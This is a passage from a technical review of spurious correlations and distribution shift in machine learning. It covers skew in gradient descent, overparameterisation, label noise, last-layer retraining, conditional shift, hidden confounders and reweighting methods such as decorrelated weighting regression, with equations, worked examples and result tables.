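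The first expression is the margin of the majority cases and the second that of the minority. The majority's margin grows faster because these cases contribute more to the average loss. For $p=0.9$, the ratio $w_u/w_s$ develops as follows:

| Training time $t$ | Near 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_u/w_s$ | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Gradient descent never reduces $w_u$, the weight on the unstable feature. This weight rises towards $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 here, and the feature becomes less important only because $w_s$, the weight on the stable feature, keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic because the gradients shrink along with the loss.

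The classifier gets all four points right throughout, so this skew causes errors only if the test cases change in some further way. At $t=1{,}000$, an unstable feature with the wrong sign has to be about six times as strong as in training to reverse a prediction. A weaker one would be enough in cases that are hard to classify by their stable features.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the effect of statistical skew on neural networks by making two copies of a set of 30,000 digit images. The unstable feature matched the label in one copy and not in the other. They duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, so any added reliance on the unstable feature must come from statistical skew. The network trained with the duplicates was more vulnerable to changes in the feature than the one trained on balanced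 data. The result was similar for small colour photographs, but even the network trained on balanced photographs was not completely robust. The researchers suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

Stopping training at a better time may not help much. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tracked ERM models during training on data from several sources, where the association between source and label changed at test time. It measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst. This accuracy was high from the start on the training distribution, but under the shift it improved slowly or even declined. Accuracy under the shift never came close to accuracy on the training distribution, so even using the test data to choose the stopping point would not have closed the gap.

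### Model size and the number of exceptions

Repeating or upweighting minority cases removes statistical skew, but it does not supply the hard minority cases whose absence causes geometric skew. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, used two image datasets to show how much this matters for overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training case. In Waterbirds, birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men make up 1% of the data. The images in each dataset are grouped by their combination of label and unstable feature.

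Giving every group the same total weight in training reduces worst-group error in small networks, but large networks lose this benefit. With this weighting, the narrowest network on CelebA had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the error exceeded 60% in networks wide enough to fit all the training data. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best overparameterised one 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets. A smaller model is not enough without weighting, because plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every size.

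Sagawa and colleagues explain this by gradient descent's tendency to find solutions that memorise few training cases. An overparameterised model can fit an isolated exception by using irrelevant details of that case, but this increases the norm of its weights. Among the solutions with no training error, gradient descent tends towards those with small norms.

Their simulation allows a rough count. It has 3,000 training cases, and the unstable attribute matches the label in 90% of them. The inputs reveal this attribute almost perfectly, so a model that relies on it has about 300 exceptions to memorise. The stable inputs are noisier: even their best linear combination gets about 16% of cases wrong, or some 480. The unstable rule is therefore cheaper. In balanced data it would leave 1,500 exceptions, and in that setting larger models did in fact have lower worst-group error. (Unlike the tasks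 of Nagarajan and colleagues, this one has no stable rule that fits everything without memorisation.)

Discarding majority cases changes the count. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a balanced 3.4% of the data and reduced worst-group error to 15.1%. Its average error of 11.1% was about the same as that of the best small model trained on all the data. Weighting the cases instead leaves the count unchanged, because an overparameterised linear model converges to the same maximum-margin classifier whatever positive weights the cases have.

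The scale of a feature matters too. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the squared norm in terms of the directions in which the inputs vary independently:

$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ the weight after rescaling that direction to unit variance. A direction with 25 times the variance costs a twenty-fifth as much to use. Whitening, which rescales the data so that all these variances are equal, removes the preference without anyone having to know which feature is unstable. In their simulation, the unstable feature had five times the scale of the stable one and matched the label in 90% of training cases. Whitening gave nearly perfect worst-group accuracy as long as there were fewer noise inputs than cases. The remedy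 depends on the unstable feature being the one with the larger variance. Where the stable feature varies more, whitening would remove a helpful preference.

Tuning on held-out data from the training distribution can favour an unstable feature here too. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for high-dimensional regression, there is a trade-off between reducing reliance on such a feature and reducing test loss on that distribution.

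### Label noise

Wrong labels also have to be memorised, and one might expect them to burden stable and unstable rules equally. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, showed that they favour the unstable one. Suppose that the unstable feature matches the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ cases and that a random fraction $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. A model that uses the stable features has $\eta n$ cases to memorise. A model that uses the unstable feature has to memorise every case in which the feature disagrees with the recorded label:

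$$n\big[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta\big]=\eta n+n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

The last term is the number of additional cases the unstable rule has to memorise, and it shrinks as the noise grows. With 1,000 cases, $\gamma=0.99$ and no noise, the unstable rule has ten cases to memorise and the stable rule has none. With 25% noise, the unstable rule has 255 and the stable rule has 250. The difference halves because a quarter of the ten exceptions now have a wrong label that agrees with the unstable feature, so only the stable rule has to memorise them.

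If memorising a case adds $C$ to the squared norm, the unstable rule has the smaller total norm whenever

$$\lVert w_{\text{stable}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{unstable}}\rVert^2\ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C,$$

where the left side compares the weights on the features themselves. Dropping the unstable feature would spare the model only a few exceptions, and the larger weights on the stable features can cost more than that. The right side grows with $n$, so more data should help, unlike in the linear examples where the unstable input added information. In Qiao and Low's simulations it did.

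Qiao and Low expected that methods penalising differences between environments would resist label noise. For example, the penalty in invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reverses the gradient once the model becomes too confident about a case, which hinders memorisation. The prediction held on Coloured MNIST, a set of coloured digits. Colour matched the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% at test time. ERM was competitive without added noise, but IRM and a related method, V-REx, did clearly better as the noise increased.

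On photographs, IRM and V-REx did not consistently beat ERM. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each and made 10% of the labels wrong. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 64.6% for ERM, 63.3% for IRM and 66.6% for V-REx. On CelebA it was 65.4% for ERM, 62.4% for IRM and 69.9% for V-REx. When they instead used the four groups as environments, ERM beat both methods on both datasets.

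They suggest three reasons. Networks that have already learned from millions of other images need fewer training steps, which leaves less time for memorising. The unstable feature may also be no easier to learn than the stable one. A person's gender is not obviously simpler to recognise than blond hair, whereas a digit's colour is much simpler to recognise than its shape. The share of matching cases also differed by less than two percentage points between the environments made from photographs, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST, so there was little difference for the penalties to act on. These are conjectures, although the last follows directly from how the methods work.

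### The features or the final layer?

The final layer of a network is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. A network may therefore fail either because its features do not represent the stable information or because its final layer gives those features the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tried to separate these two causes in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*.

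An ERM network trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background improved from 38.4% to 94%. All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which may explain some of their ability to recognise birds.

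Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also tested networks on images with an easy digit, a 0 or a 1, above a harder picture. When the digit matched the label in every training case, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then fitted a new linear classifier to the network's features, using balanced data. This classified the harder picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training cases, the new classifier did well with all three types of picture. ERM can thus fail to learn a stable feature, but in these experiments it did so only when the correlation was perfect and the stable feature was much harder to learn than the unstable one.

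Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, keeps the features of an ERM network and fits a new final layer to a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, and negation words are the unstable feature. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the unstable feature.

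| Dataset | ERM, worst group | New final layer, worst group | ERM, mean | New final layer, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The mean, which weights the groups by their share of the training data, fell on every dataset. Group-based worst-case training, which requires group labels for the whole training set, had similar worst-group results. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for this purpose.

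Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, made a similar claim about new environments, such as sketches when the training data contain photographs and paintings. They trained a network by ERM on the training environments, froze its features and fitted a linear classifier with labelled examples from all environments, including the test one. They call this "cheating" because labels from the test environment would not normally be available. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points above the best existing methods and usually close to that of a whole network trained on all environments, though on a few the gap was about five points. Classifiers fitted to features from before the ERM training did not reliably do as well, so that training had contributed something useful.

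The experiment shows that good weights for the final layer exist, but finding them required labels from the target. Without those labels, the gains were much smaller. On the clip-art images of DomainNet, for example, a final layer fitted by ERM scored 57.6%, one fitted by IRM scored 60.9%, and one fitted by ERM with equal weight for each training environment scored 61.0%. Balancing the environments may therefore account for IRM's whole gain over ordinary ERM, although Rosenfeld and colleagues present results like IRM's as evidence that invariance methods help linear classifiers.

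Later work also suggests that group balance matters. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the final layer on held-out data sometimes helps even when nobody has deliberately balanced the groups. Retraining improved greatly on ERM when the group proportions were more even than in the training data, but brought no improvement when they were the same. The error may arise in the final layer, but refitting that layer to equally unbalanced data will repeat it. The experiments did not support the initial hypothesis that held-out data give a better maximum-margin classifier because the network has not already fitted its features to them. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels in fact balanced the groups indirectly.

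Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied deep feature reweighting, which retrains the final layer on balanced data, to medical data. They concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

Better features can also matter more than a better final layer. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) fitted pooled logistic regressions to frozen features from several large pretrained networks, using PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracy on the held-out style was 87.6% with the smallest DINOv2 network, 96.1% with the largest one tested and 98.6% with the largest CLIP network. Giving the classifier information about the environment added 1.4 percentage points for the smallest DINOv2 network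 and nothing for the largest CLIP network. CLIP was trained on web images and captions, which include many drawings and cartoons, so the held-out styles were probably not new to it.

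## What makes the failure larger or smaller?

A pooled fit loses more accuracy in a new environment when it relies more on an unstable feature and when that feature's relation to the outcome changes more. Researchers can control both factors in Coloured MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits.

### Strength of the correlation and size of the change

The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Arjovsky and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the labels, so even a perfect classifier based on the digit's shape predicts the recorded label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match its recorded label, but used the wrong colour with probability $e$, the flip rate. Environments differ only in $e$. Colour carries no information about the label at a flip rate of 0.5, and reveals it perfectly at a rate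 of 1, with the two colours swapped.

The choice between shape and colour matters only when they predict different labels. If the average flip rate in training is $\bar e$, shape is right and colour wrong in a fraction $0.75\,\bar e$ of cases, and the reverse is true in a fraction $0.25\,(1-\bar e)$. The best rule for the pooled data therefore uses shape if $\bar e$ is above 0.25 and colour if it is below. With the usual training rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the rule uses colour and is right in 85% of training cases, but in only 10% of test cases at the usual test rate of 0.9. With an average training rate of 0.3, it would use shape and be right 75% of the time, both in training and at any test rate.

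Real networks change less abruptly. Zheng and Teng trained ERM networks on two pairs of environments, and another on greyscale images as a reference:

| Training data | Accuracy at flip rate 0.1 | Accuracy at flip rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates 0.1 and 0.2 | 83.6% | 28.3% |
| Flip rates 0.1 and 0.5 | 76.3% | 49.5% |
| Greyscale images | 64.6% | 64.5% |

The greyscale network's accuracy is ten points below the 75% that perfect shape recognition would give. When a network recognises shape this imperfectly, a colour that agrees with the label 70% of the time can still predict the label better than shape does for many images. This probably explains why the network trained at 0.1 and 0.5 kept using colour.

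Let $A$ be a classifier's accuracy on images whose colour matches the label and $B$ its accuracy on the others. Its accuracy at flip rate $e$ is $(1-e)A+eB$, so moving from training to test costs it

$$(e_{\text{test}}-e_{\text{train}})\,(A-B).$$

The first factor is the size and direction of the change in the flip rate. The second, $A-B$, measures how much the classifier relies on colour, which depends on training. From the accuracies in the table, $A-B$ is about 69 percentage points for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.2, and about 34 for the one trained at 0.1 and 0.5. Each rise of 0.1 in the flip rate therefore lowers their accuracy by about 7 and 3 points, respectively. A fall in the flip rate would make both more accurate. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) derives an error bound that grows with the distance between the training and test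 distributions. Bounds of this kind do not distinguish a rise from a fall, because they limit only how large the error can become.

Squared error rises faster than this. The earlier pooled fit puts weights of 0.2 on $X_1$ and 0.8 on $X_2$. Suppose that in the new environment $X_2=\beta Y+u$, where $u$ has variance 0.25. In training, $\beta$ was 1.

| $\beta$ in the new environment | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
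|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.80 | 5.96 |

Weakening the relation by half raises the pooled fit's error more than strengthening it by half, and reversing it raises the error far more than removing it. But $X_1$ alone has an error of 1, so the pooled fit still predicts better for any $\beta$ between about 0.32, where the unstable relation has lost about two-thirds of its strength, and 1.93.

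### Covariate shift or conditional shift

In real tabular data, large losses of accuracy come mostly from conditional shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues built a testbed called WhyShift from American census records and traffic data. They trained models on data from one place or year, tested them on data from another, and divided each loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the distribution of inputs and a part due to changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, the conditional shift.

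The division works through a third distribution of inputs, $S$, with density proportional to $pq/(p+q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the input densities in the source and the target. $S$ gives weight only to inputs that are reasonably common in both. Let $\ell_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss at input $x$ under the source's relation between inputs and outcome, and $\ell_Q(x)$ the same under the target's. Then

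$$R_Q-R_P=\big(\mathbb{E}_S\ell_P-\mathbb{E}_P\ell_P\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S\ell_Q-\mathbb{E}_S\ell_P\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q\ell_Q-\mathbb{E}_S\ell_Q\big).$$

Only the inputs change in the outer terms, and only the relation changes in the middle one. Suppose 80% of people in the source are young and 80% of those in the target are old. A model's error rate is 0.1 for the young and 0.2 for the old under the source's relation, and 0.2 and 0.3 under the target's. If $S$ contains equal numbers of each, the error rises from 0.12 on the source to 0.15 on $S$ under the source's relation, then to 0.25 on $S$ under the target's relation, and finally to 0.28 on the target. Conditional shift accounts for 0.10 of the total rise of 0.16, or about 63%.

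Liu and colleagues examined 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Conditional shift explained over half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and over 60% of the drop in 70% of them. (In their introduction, they say it was the main cause in 80% of pairs.) Conditional shift was again the most common kind in a 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which covers eight datasets instead of five.

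Their individual examples vary a good deal. The last column of the table below shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across thousands of model configurations.

| Data and change | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share from conditional shift | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
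| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly old Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last case by resampling, because the natural shifts offered few clear examples of covariate shift. It shows that covariate shift alone can reduce performance by 11 points. But when the change in inputs explains most of the drop, the models that do best on the training distribution also tend to do best on the shifted one, so ordinary validation remains useful for choosing among them. It is much less useful under strong conditional shift.

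The percentages depend on the decomposition and on Liu and colleagues' baseline, a tree-ensemble model (XGBoost). The percentages also come from data with fairly few columns. Liu and colleagues suspect that conditional shift is common in such data because important features are missing, such as the local economic conditions that affect income. In image classification, the input contains most of what determines the label, because people usually assign the label by looking at the picture.

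### Shifts in a hidden cause

A missing feature that influences both the inputs and the outcome is a hidden confounder. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that when the confounder's distribution changes, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change together. In their simulation, the outcome rises with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. IRM, V-REx and group-based worst-case training gave similarly wrong results.

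A simplified version shows why. Let the hidden quantity $\mu$ be constant within an environment, and let

$$X=\mu+v,\qquad Y=X-2\mu+\varepsilon,$$

where $v$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent with variance 1. Within any environment the slope of $Y$ on $X$ is 1. With three equally large environments at $\mu=-3$, 0 and 3, the pooled slope is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}=\frac{7-12}{7}=-0.71.$$

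Yet replacing this slope with the correct one would make the predictions much worse. Over the three environments, the pooled line has an average squared error of 4.4, while a line through the origin with slope 1 has an error of 25. The pooled slope misstates the effect of $X$ on $Y$, but it captures useful information about $\mu$. Improving on the pooled line requires giving the model information about the environment. Adding the environment's mean of $X$ as a second input recovers the true relation and reduces the error to 1. Computing that mean for a new environment requires only unlabelled data.

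Reddy and colleagues similarly added each environment's mean, standard deviation and quantiles of $X$ to the regression. This restored the right slope, but adding a covariate that carried information about the hidden confounder improved the predictions further.

### When the best prediction depends on the environment

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* gives a general account of how much knowledge of the environment is worth. Under posterior drift, the same input calls for different predictions in different environments. The analysis compares the best classifier that sees only the input $X$ with the best one that also sees $M$, some information about the environment. Their error rates are $R_{\text{pool}}$ and $R_{\text{inf}}$. The margin $\gamma(x,m)$ is the probability of the most likely class minus that of the second most likely, given $x$ and $m$. Then

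$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{disagree}\}\big]\;\le\;R_{\text{pool}}-R_{\text{inf}}\;\le\;P(\text{disagree}),$$

where "disagree" means that the two classifiers make different predictions. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two independent draws of $M$ for the same input call for different predictions with probability at least $\epsilon$, the gain is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$.

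Suppose there are two equally common types of hospital. For a fifth of patients, the probability of a complication is 0.8 in one type and 0.2 in the other. For everyone else it is 0.9 in both. The pooled probability for the first group is 0.5, so a pooled classifier misclassifies half of them, while one that also uses the type of hospital misclassifies a fifth. The overall gain is $0.2\times0.3=0.06$. The simpler bound guarantees half of that, since $\gamma=0.6$ and $\epsilon=0.1$.

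If the two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6 instead, both classifiers would predict a complication in either hospital and the gain would be zero. A conditional shift makes a pooled classifier's probabilities wrong, but it makes the classifier inferior only if it changes the best prediction.

The paper's largest gain is on a dataset in which annotators rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale and often disagreed. Each annotator counts as an environment. A pooled language model matched 49.1% of the ratings, and IRM and worst-case training did no better. Adding a description of the annotator raised accuracy to 90.5%. The description covers a dozen details, from age to politics, which may be nearly enough to identify a person, so part of the gain could come from recognising annotators who also rated training sentences. On Amazon reviews by 1,334 people who were not in the training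 data, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

The form of the model also mattered. With frozen language features, a linear classifier gained less than one point from information about the annotators, while a small neural network gained 23 to 30 points. A linear classifier can learn that some people give higher ratings overall, but not that they read particular sentences differently.

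### Number of training environments

Without such information, a single rule has to serve every environment. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) uses a quantity called the domain shattering dimension to describe how many environments one must sample to find a rule that works in nearly all of them.

A rule is acceptable in an environment if its error there is at most $\tau$, say 0.3. A set of environments is shattered if, for every subset, some candidate rule has an error below $\tau-\alpha$ in each environment in that subset and above $\tau$ in each of the rest. Two hospitals are shattered if the candidates include a rule that does well in both, one that does well only in the first, one that does well only in the second, and one that fails in both. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set. When $d$ is large, good results in the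 hospitals sampled so far are weak evidence of how a rule will do in the next one.

Suppose that some candidate does well in every environment, with a little room to spare below $\tau-\alpha$. Dwork and colleagues choose the candidate whose worst error over $n$ randomly sampled environments is lowest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

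$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that, apart from the squared logarithm, no method can do much better in general, so the number of environments has to grow roughly in proportion to $d$. If the environments are similar enough that a rule cannot succeed in one and fail in another, $d$ is 1. Otherwise, $d$ is at most of order $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is.

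This guarantee does not cover ERM. Dwork and colleagues give a toy case with two candidates. One has an error of 0.3 in every environment, and the other has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM tends to pick the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. Sampling more environments makes this choice more likely. ERM picks the second candidate 77% of the time with seven equally large training environments, and about 98% of the time with 101. A rule that compares the candidates' errors in their worst training environments picks the first whenever the sample includes an environment where the second has an error of 0.5, which happens 99% of the time with seven environments.

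Dwork and colleagues count this as a failure of ERM. That is correct if an error of 0.5 is unacceptable anywhere, but not if only the average error matters.

### Variety among training environments

Zheng and Teng argue that larger differences among the training environments bring ERM closer to an invariant predictor. Their main evidence is the improvement on Coloured MNIST when they replaced the training rates 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.5. This change makes the environments differ more, but it also makes colour a weaker predictor. Colour's average agreement with the label falls from 85% to 70%, which is below the 75% accuracy achievable from shape.

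For ERM, the weaker average correlation is a sufficient explanation. Pooling equally large environments with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.5 gives the same distribution of images and labels as a single environment with a rate of 0.3. ERM doesn't use the environment labels, so it must learn the same rule from both, apart from chance differences. More variety between environments can even do harm. For example, environments with rates of 0.2 and 0 differ more than two environments with a rate of 0.2, but they raise colour's average agreement with the label from 80% to 90%.

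Zheng and Teng also ran ten comparisons in which they kept the first rate at 0.1 and raised the second. As the gap between the rates grew from 0.1 to 0.55, accuracy at a flip rate of 0.9 rose from 28% to 56%. But with the first rate fixed, the average flip rate always rises by half as much as the gap, so no regression on these results can separate their effects.

Their linear experiment has the same problem. It uses the earlier model with $X_2=Y+u$ (up to a scaling of $X_1$) and compares three environments, where $u$ has variance 1, 2 and 3, with thirty, where the variance ranges from 1 to 30. The pooled weight on $X_2$ falls from 0.33 to 0.06 because the average variance of $u$ rises from 2 to 15.5. A single environment with variance 15.5 would also give a weight of 0.06.

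If one averaged the separate weights from each environment, as Zheng and Teng do, differences in variance between environments would make the failure larger when the average variance stays the same. Two environments with variances of 0.1 and 3.9 would give $X_2$ an average weight of 0.56, compared with 0.33 for two environments that each have a variance of 2. Pooled least squares gives 0.33 in both cases.

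Nor does their theorem support the claim. It assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most $\alpha$ for any two of the $E$ training environments. It then gives an upper limit on the share of environments in which an estimated rule is far from the true one:

$$1-\frac{\alpha+\ln 2}{\ln(E-1)}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2E}}.$$

The limit falls as $\alpha$ rises, which Zheng and Teng interpret as a benefit of larger shifts. But $\alpha$ is only an upper bound, so identical environments satisfy the assumption for any $\alpha$. The theorem also applies to every estimate, however poor. With 1,001 environments, $\alpha=\ln 500$ and $\delta=0.05$, it would imply that any rule is close to the truth in 96% of environments, which cannot be right. Expressions like the first part of this limit usually come from Fano's inequality, which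 gives a lower limit on error, not an upper one.

In the hidden-confounder example, the pooled fit gets worse when the environments differ more. With environments at $\mu=-0.5$, 0 and 0.5, the pooled slope is 0.71, fairly close to the slope of 1 within each environment. Moving the environments to $-3$, 0 and 3 changes the pooled slope to $-0.71$.

Adding a training environment helps ERM ignore an unstable feature if the feature's correlation with the outcome is weaker or reversed there, because this lowers the average correlation. Methods that compare environments can gain more from the differences between them. In Zheng and Teng's experiments, when tested at a flip rate of 0.9, IRM scored 15.2% after training at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, compared with 28.3% for ERM. After training at 0.1 and 0.5, IRM scored 57.4% and ERM 49.5%. The average correlation also changed between these two training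 sets, so a cleaner test would compare rates of 0.1 and 0.5 with rates of 0.25 and 0.35, which have the same average.

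## Can reweighting the training data remove unstable correlations?

Comparing environments requires data from several of them, but an analyst may have records from only one hospital or one state. Stable learning methods are designed for this situation. They weight the training cases so that the inputs are unrelated to one another in the weighted data. An unstable feature then cannot stand in for a stable one, or for a part of the relation the model leaves out.

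### From treatment effects to prediction

The idea comes from research on treatment effects. To estimate a drug's effect from hospital records, statisticians weight the patients so that the treated and untreated groups have the same average age, blood pressure and so on. *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) adapts this to prediction in a method called Deep Global Balancing Regression. Because the stable inputs aren't known in advance, the method treats each input in turn as if it were the drug, and searches for a single set of weights that balances the other inputs in every case.

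Suppose that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers develop a lung disease, and that carrying a lighter has no effect. In the training data, 40% of people smoke and carry a lighter, 40% do neither, and 10% fall into each of the mixed groups. The disease rate is then 26% among people with a lighter and 14% among the rest. Now weight each person by one over the share of their group, which is 2.5 for the large groups and 10 for the small ones. All four groups count equally, half of the lighter carriers are smokers, and the disease rate is 20% with or without a lighter. (A regression on both inputs would also give the lighter no weight here. Balancing matters when the model omits part of the stable relation.)

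With $p$ binary inputs, the method minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\lVert\frac{\sum_i W_iX_{ij}X_{i,-j}}{\sum_i W_iX_{ij}}-\frac{\sum_i W_i(1-X_{ij})X_{i,-j}}{\sum_i W_i(1-X_{ij})}\right\rVert^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the weight of case $i$ and $X_{i,-j}$ contains all its inputs except the $j$th. Each term compares the average inputs of cases that have feature $j$ with those of cases that lack it. Weighting by one over the probability of each combination of inputs brings the sum to zero in large samples, provided that every combination occurs. This is a demanding condition. Twenty binary inputs have over a million combinations, so a dataset of 4,000 cases lacks at least 99.6% of them, and the paper's worst-case bound on the remaining imbalance reaches its maximum once half are missing. The method therefore first compresses the inputs with an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns a short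 description from which it can reconstruct the original.

Kuang and colleagues tested the method on 107,999 reactions to a handbag advertisement on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. They trained it on users in their twenties. It predicted about as well as logistic regression for that age group and better for the three older groups. However, its stability error was worse, because the share of users who liked the advertisement varied with age. After they resampled every age group to have the same share of likes, balancing did best on both measures. The resampling used outcomes from the test groups and removed part of the shift that a real advertiser would face.

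### Decorrelated Weighting Regression

In 2020, Kuang and colleagues extended the approach to continuous inputs and outcomes with Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR). It addresses the earlier problem of a linear model that leaves out $g(S)$, the nonlinear part of the stable relation. Two variables are independent if all their powers are uncorrelated, but a finite dataset cannot satisfy so many conditions. DWR penalises only the ordinary covariances:

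$$L(W)=\sum_{j\neq k}\Big(\frac1n\sum_iW_iX_{ij}X_{ik}-\frac1n\sum_iW_iX_{ij}\cdot\frac1n\sum_iW_iX_{ik}\Big)^2.$$

In large samples with a fixed number of inputs, one solution is

$$W_i=\frac{f_1(X_{i1})\,f_2(X_{i2})\cdots f_p(X_{ip})}{f(X_{i1},\dots,X_{ip})},$$

the product of the inputs' separate densities divided by their joint density. A case gets a weight above 1 if its combination of inputs is rarer than it would be if the inputs were independent. These weights remove every kind of dependence, not only covariance. Many other weights bring $L(W)$ to zero as well, so DWR adds constraints to choose among them. The full problem is

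$$\min_{W,\beta}\;\sum_iW_i\,(Y_i-X_i^\top\beta)^2$$

subject to

$$L(W)<\lambda_2,\quad \sum_j|\beta_j|<\lambda_1,\quad \frac1n\sum_iW_i^2<\lambda_3,\quad \Big(\frac1n\sum_iW_i-1\Big)^2<\lambda_4,\quad W_i\ge0.$$

The limit $\lambda_1$ is a lasso constraint on the coefficients, $\lambda_3$ keeps the weights from becoming too uneven, and $\lambda_4$ rules out the trivial solution of setting all the weights to zero. The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and every coefficient at 0. It then updates the weights by gradient descent with the coefficients fixed, updates the coefficients with the weights fixed, and repeats both steps until the loss converges. Each round takes time proportional to $np^2$.

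In the alternating updates, the step that changes the weights also lowers the weighted prediction error, so it can favour cases that the current model already fits well. The weights then depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, which can distort the relation the regression is meant to estimate. Fixing the weights before fitting the regression would avoid this.

Penalising only covariances can also leave an unstable feature in the model. In the earlier example with $Y=S+(S^2-1)+\varepsilon$ and $V=(S^2-1)+u$, a linear model gives the unstable feature $V$ a coefficient of $2/3$. Because $S$ and $V$ are already uncorrelated, equal weights satisfy the decorrelation constraint and leave that coefficient unchanged. Weights that made $S$ and $V$ fully independent would remove $V$ from the model. The squared error would then be 3 at both hospitals, instead of 1.67 at the training hospital and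 7 at the other. Analysts can come closer to independence by adding squares and products of the inputs to the penalty, but the weights must then satisfy many more conditions. Kuang and colleagues report that in their simulations the simple penalty also weakened the correlation between the unstable feature and the omitted term.

### Results in simulations

Their main simulation, described earlier, used 2,000 training cases, ten inputs and biased selection of strength $r=1.7$ on one unstable feature. The fitted models omitted a product of three stable inputs. The test environments covered a range of selection strengths, both positive, as in training, and negative. Errors here are root-mean-square.

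| Training data | Least squares: average error | Least squares: stability error | DWR: average error | DWR: stability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 inputs, $r=1.5$ | 0.486 | 0.058 | 0.476 | 0.010 |
| 10 inputs, $r=1.7$ | 0.514 | 0.090 | 0.473 | 0.012 |
| 10 inputs, $r=2.0$ | 0.568 | 0.144 | 0.476 | 0.008 |
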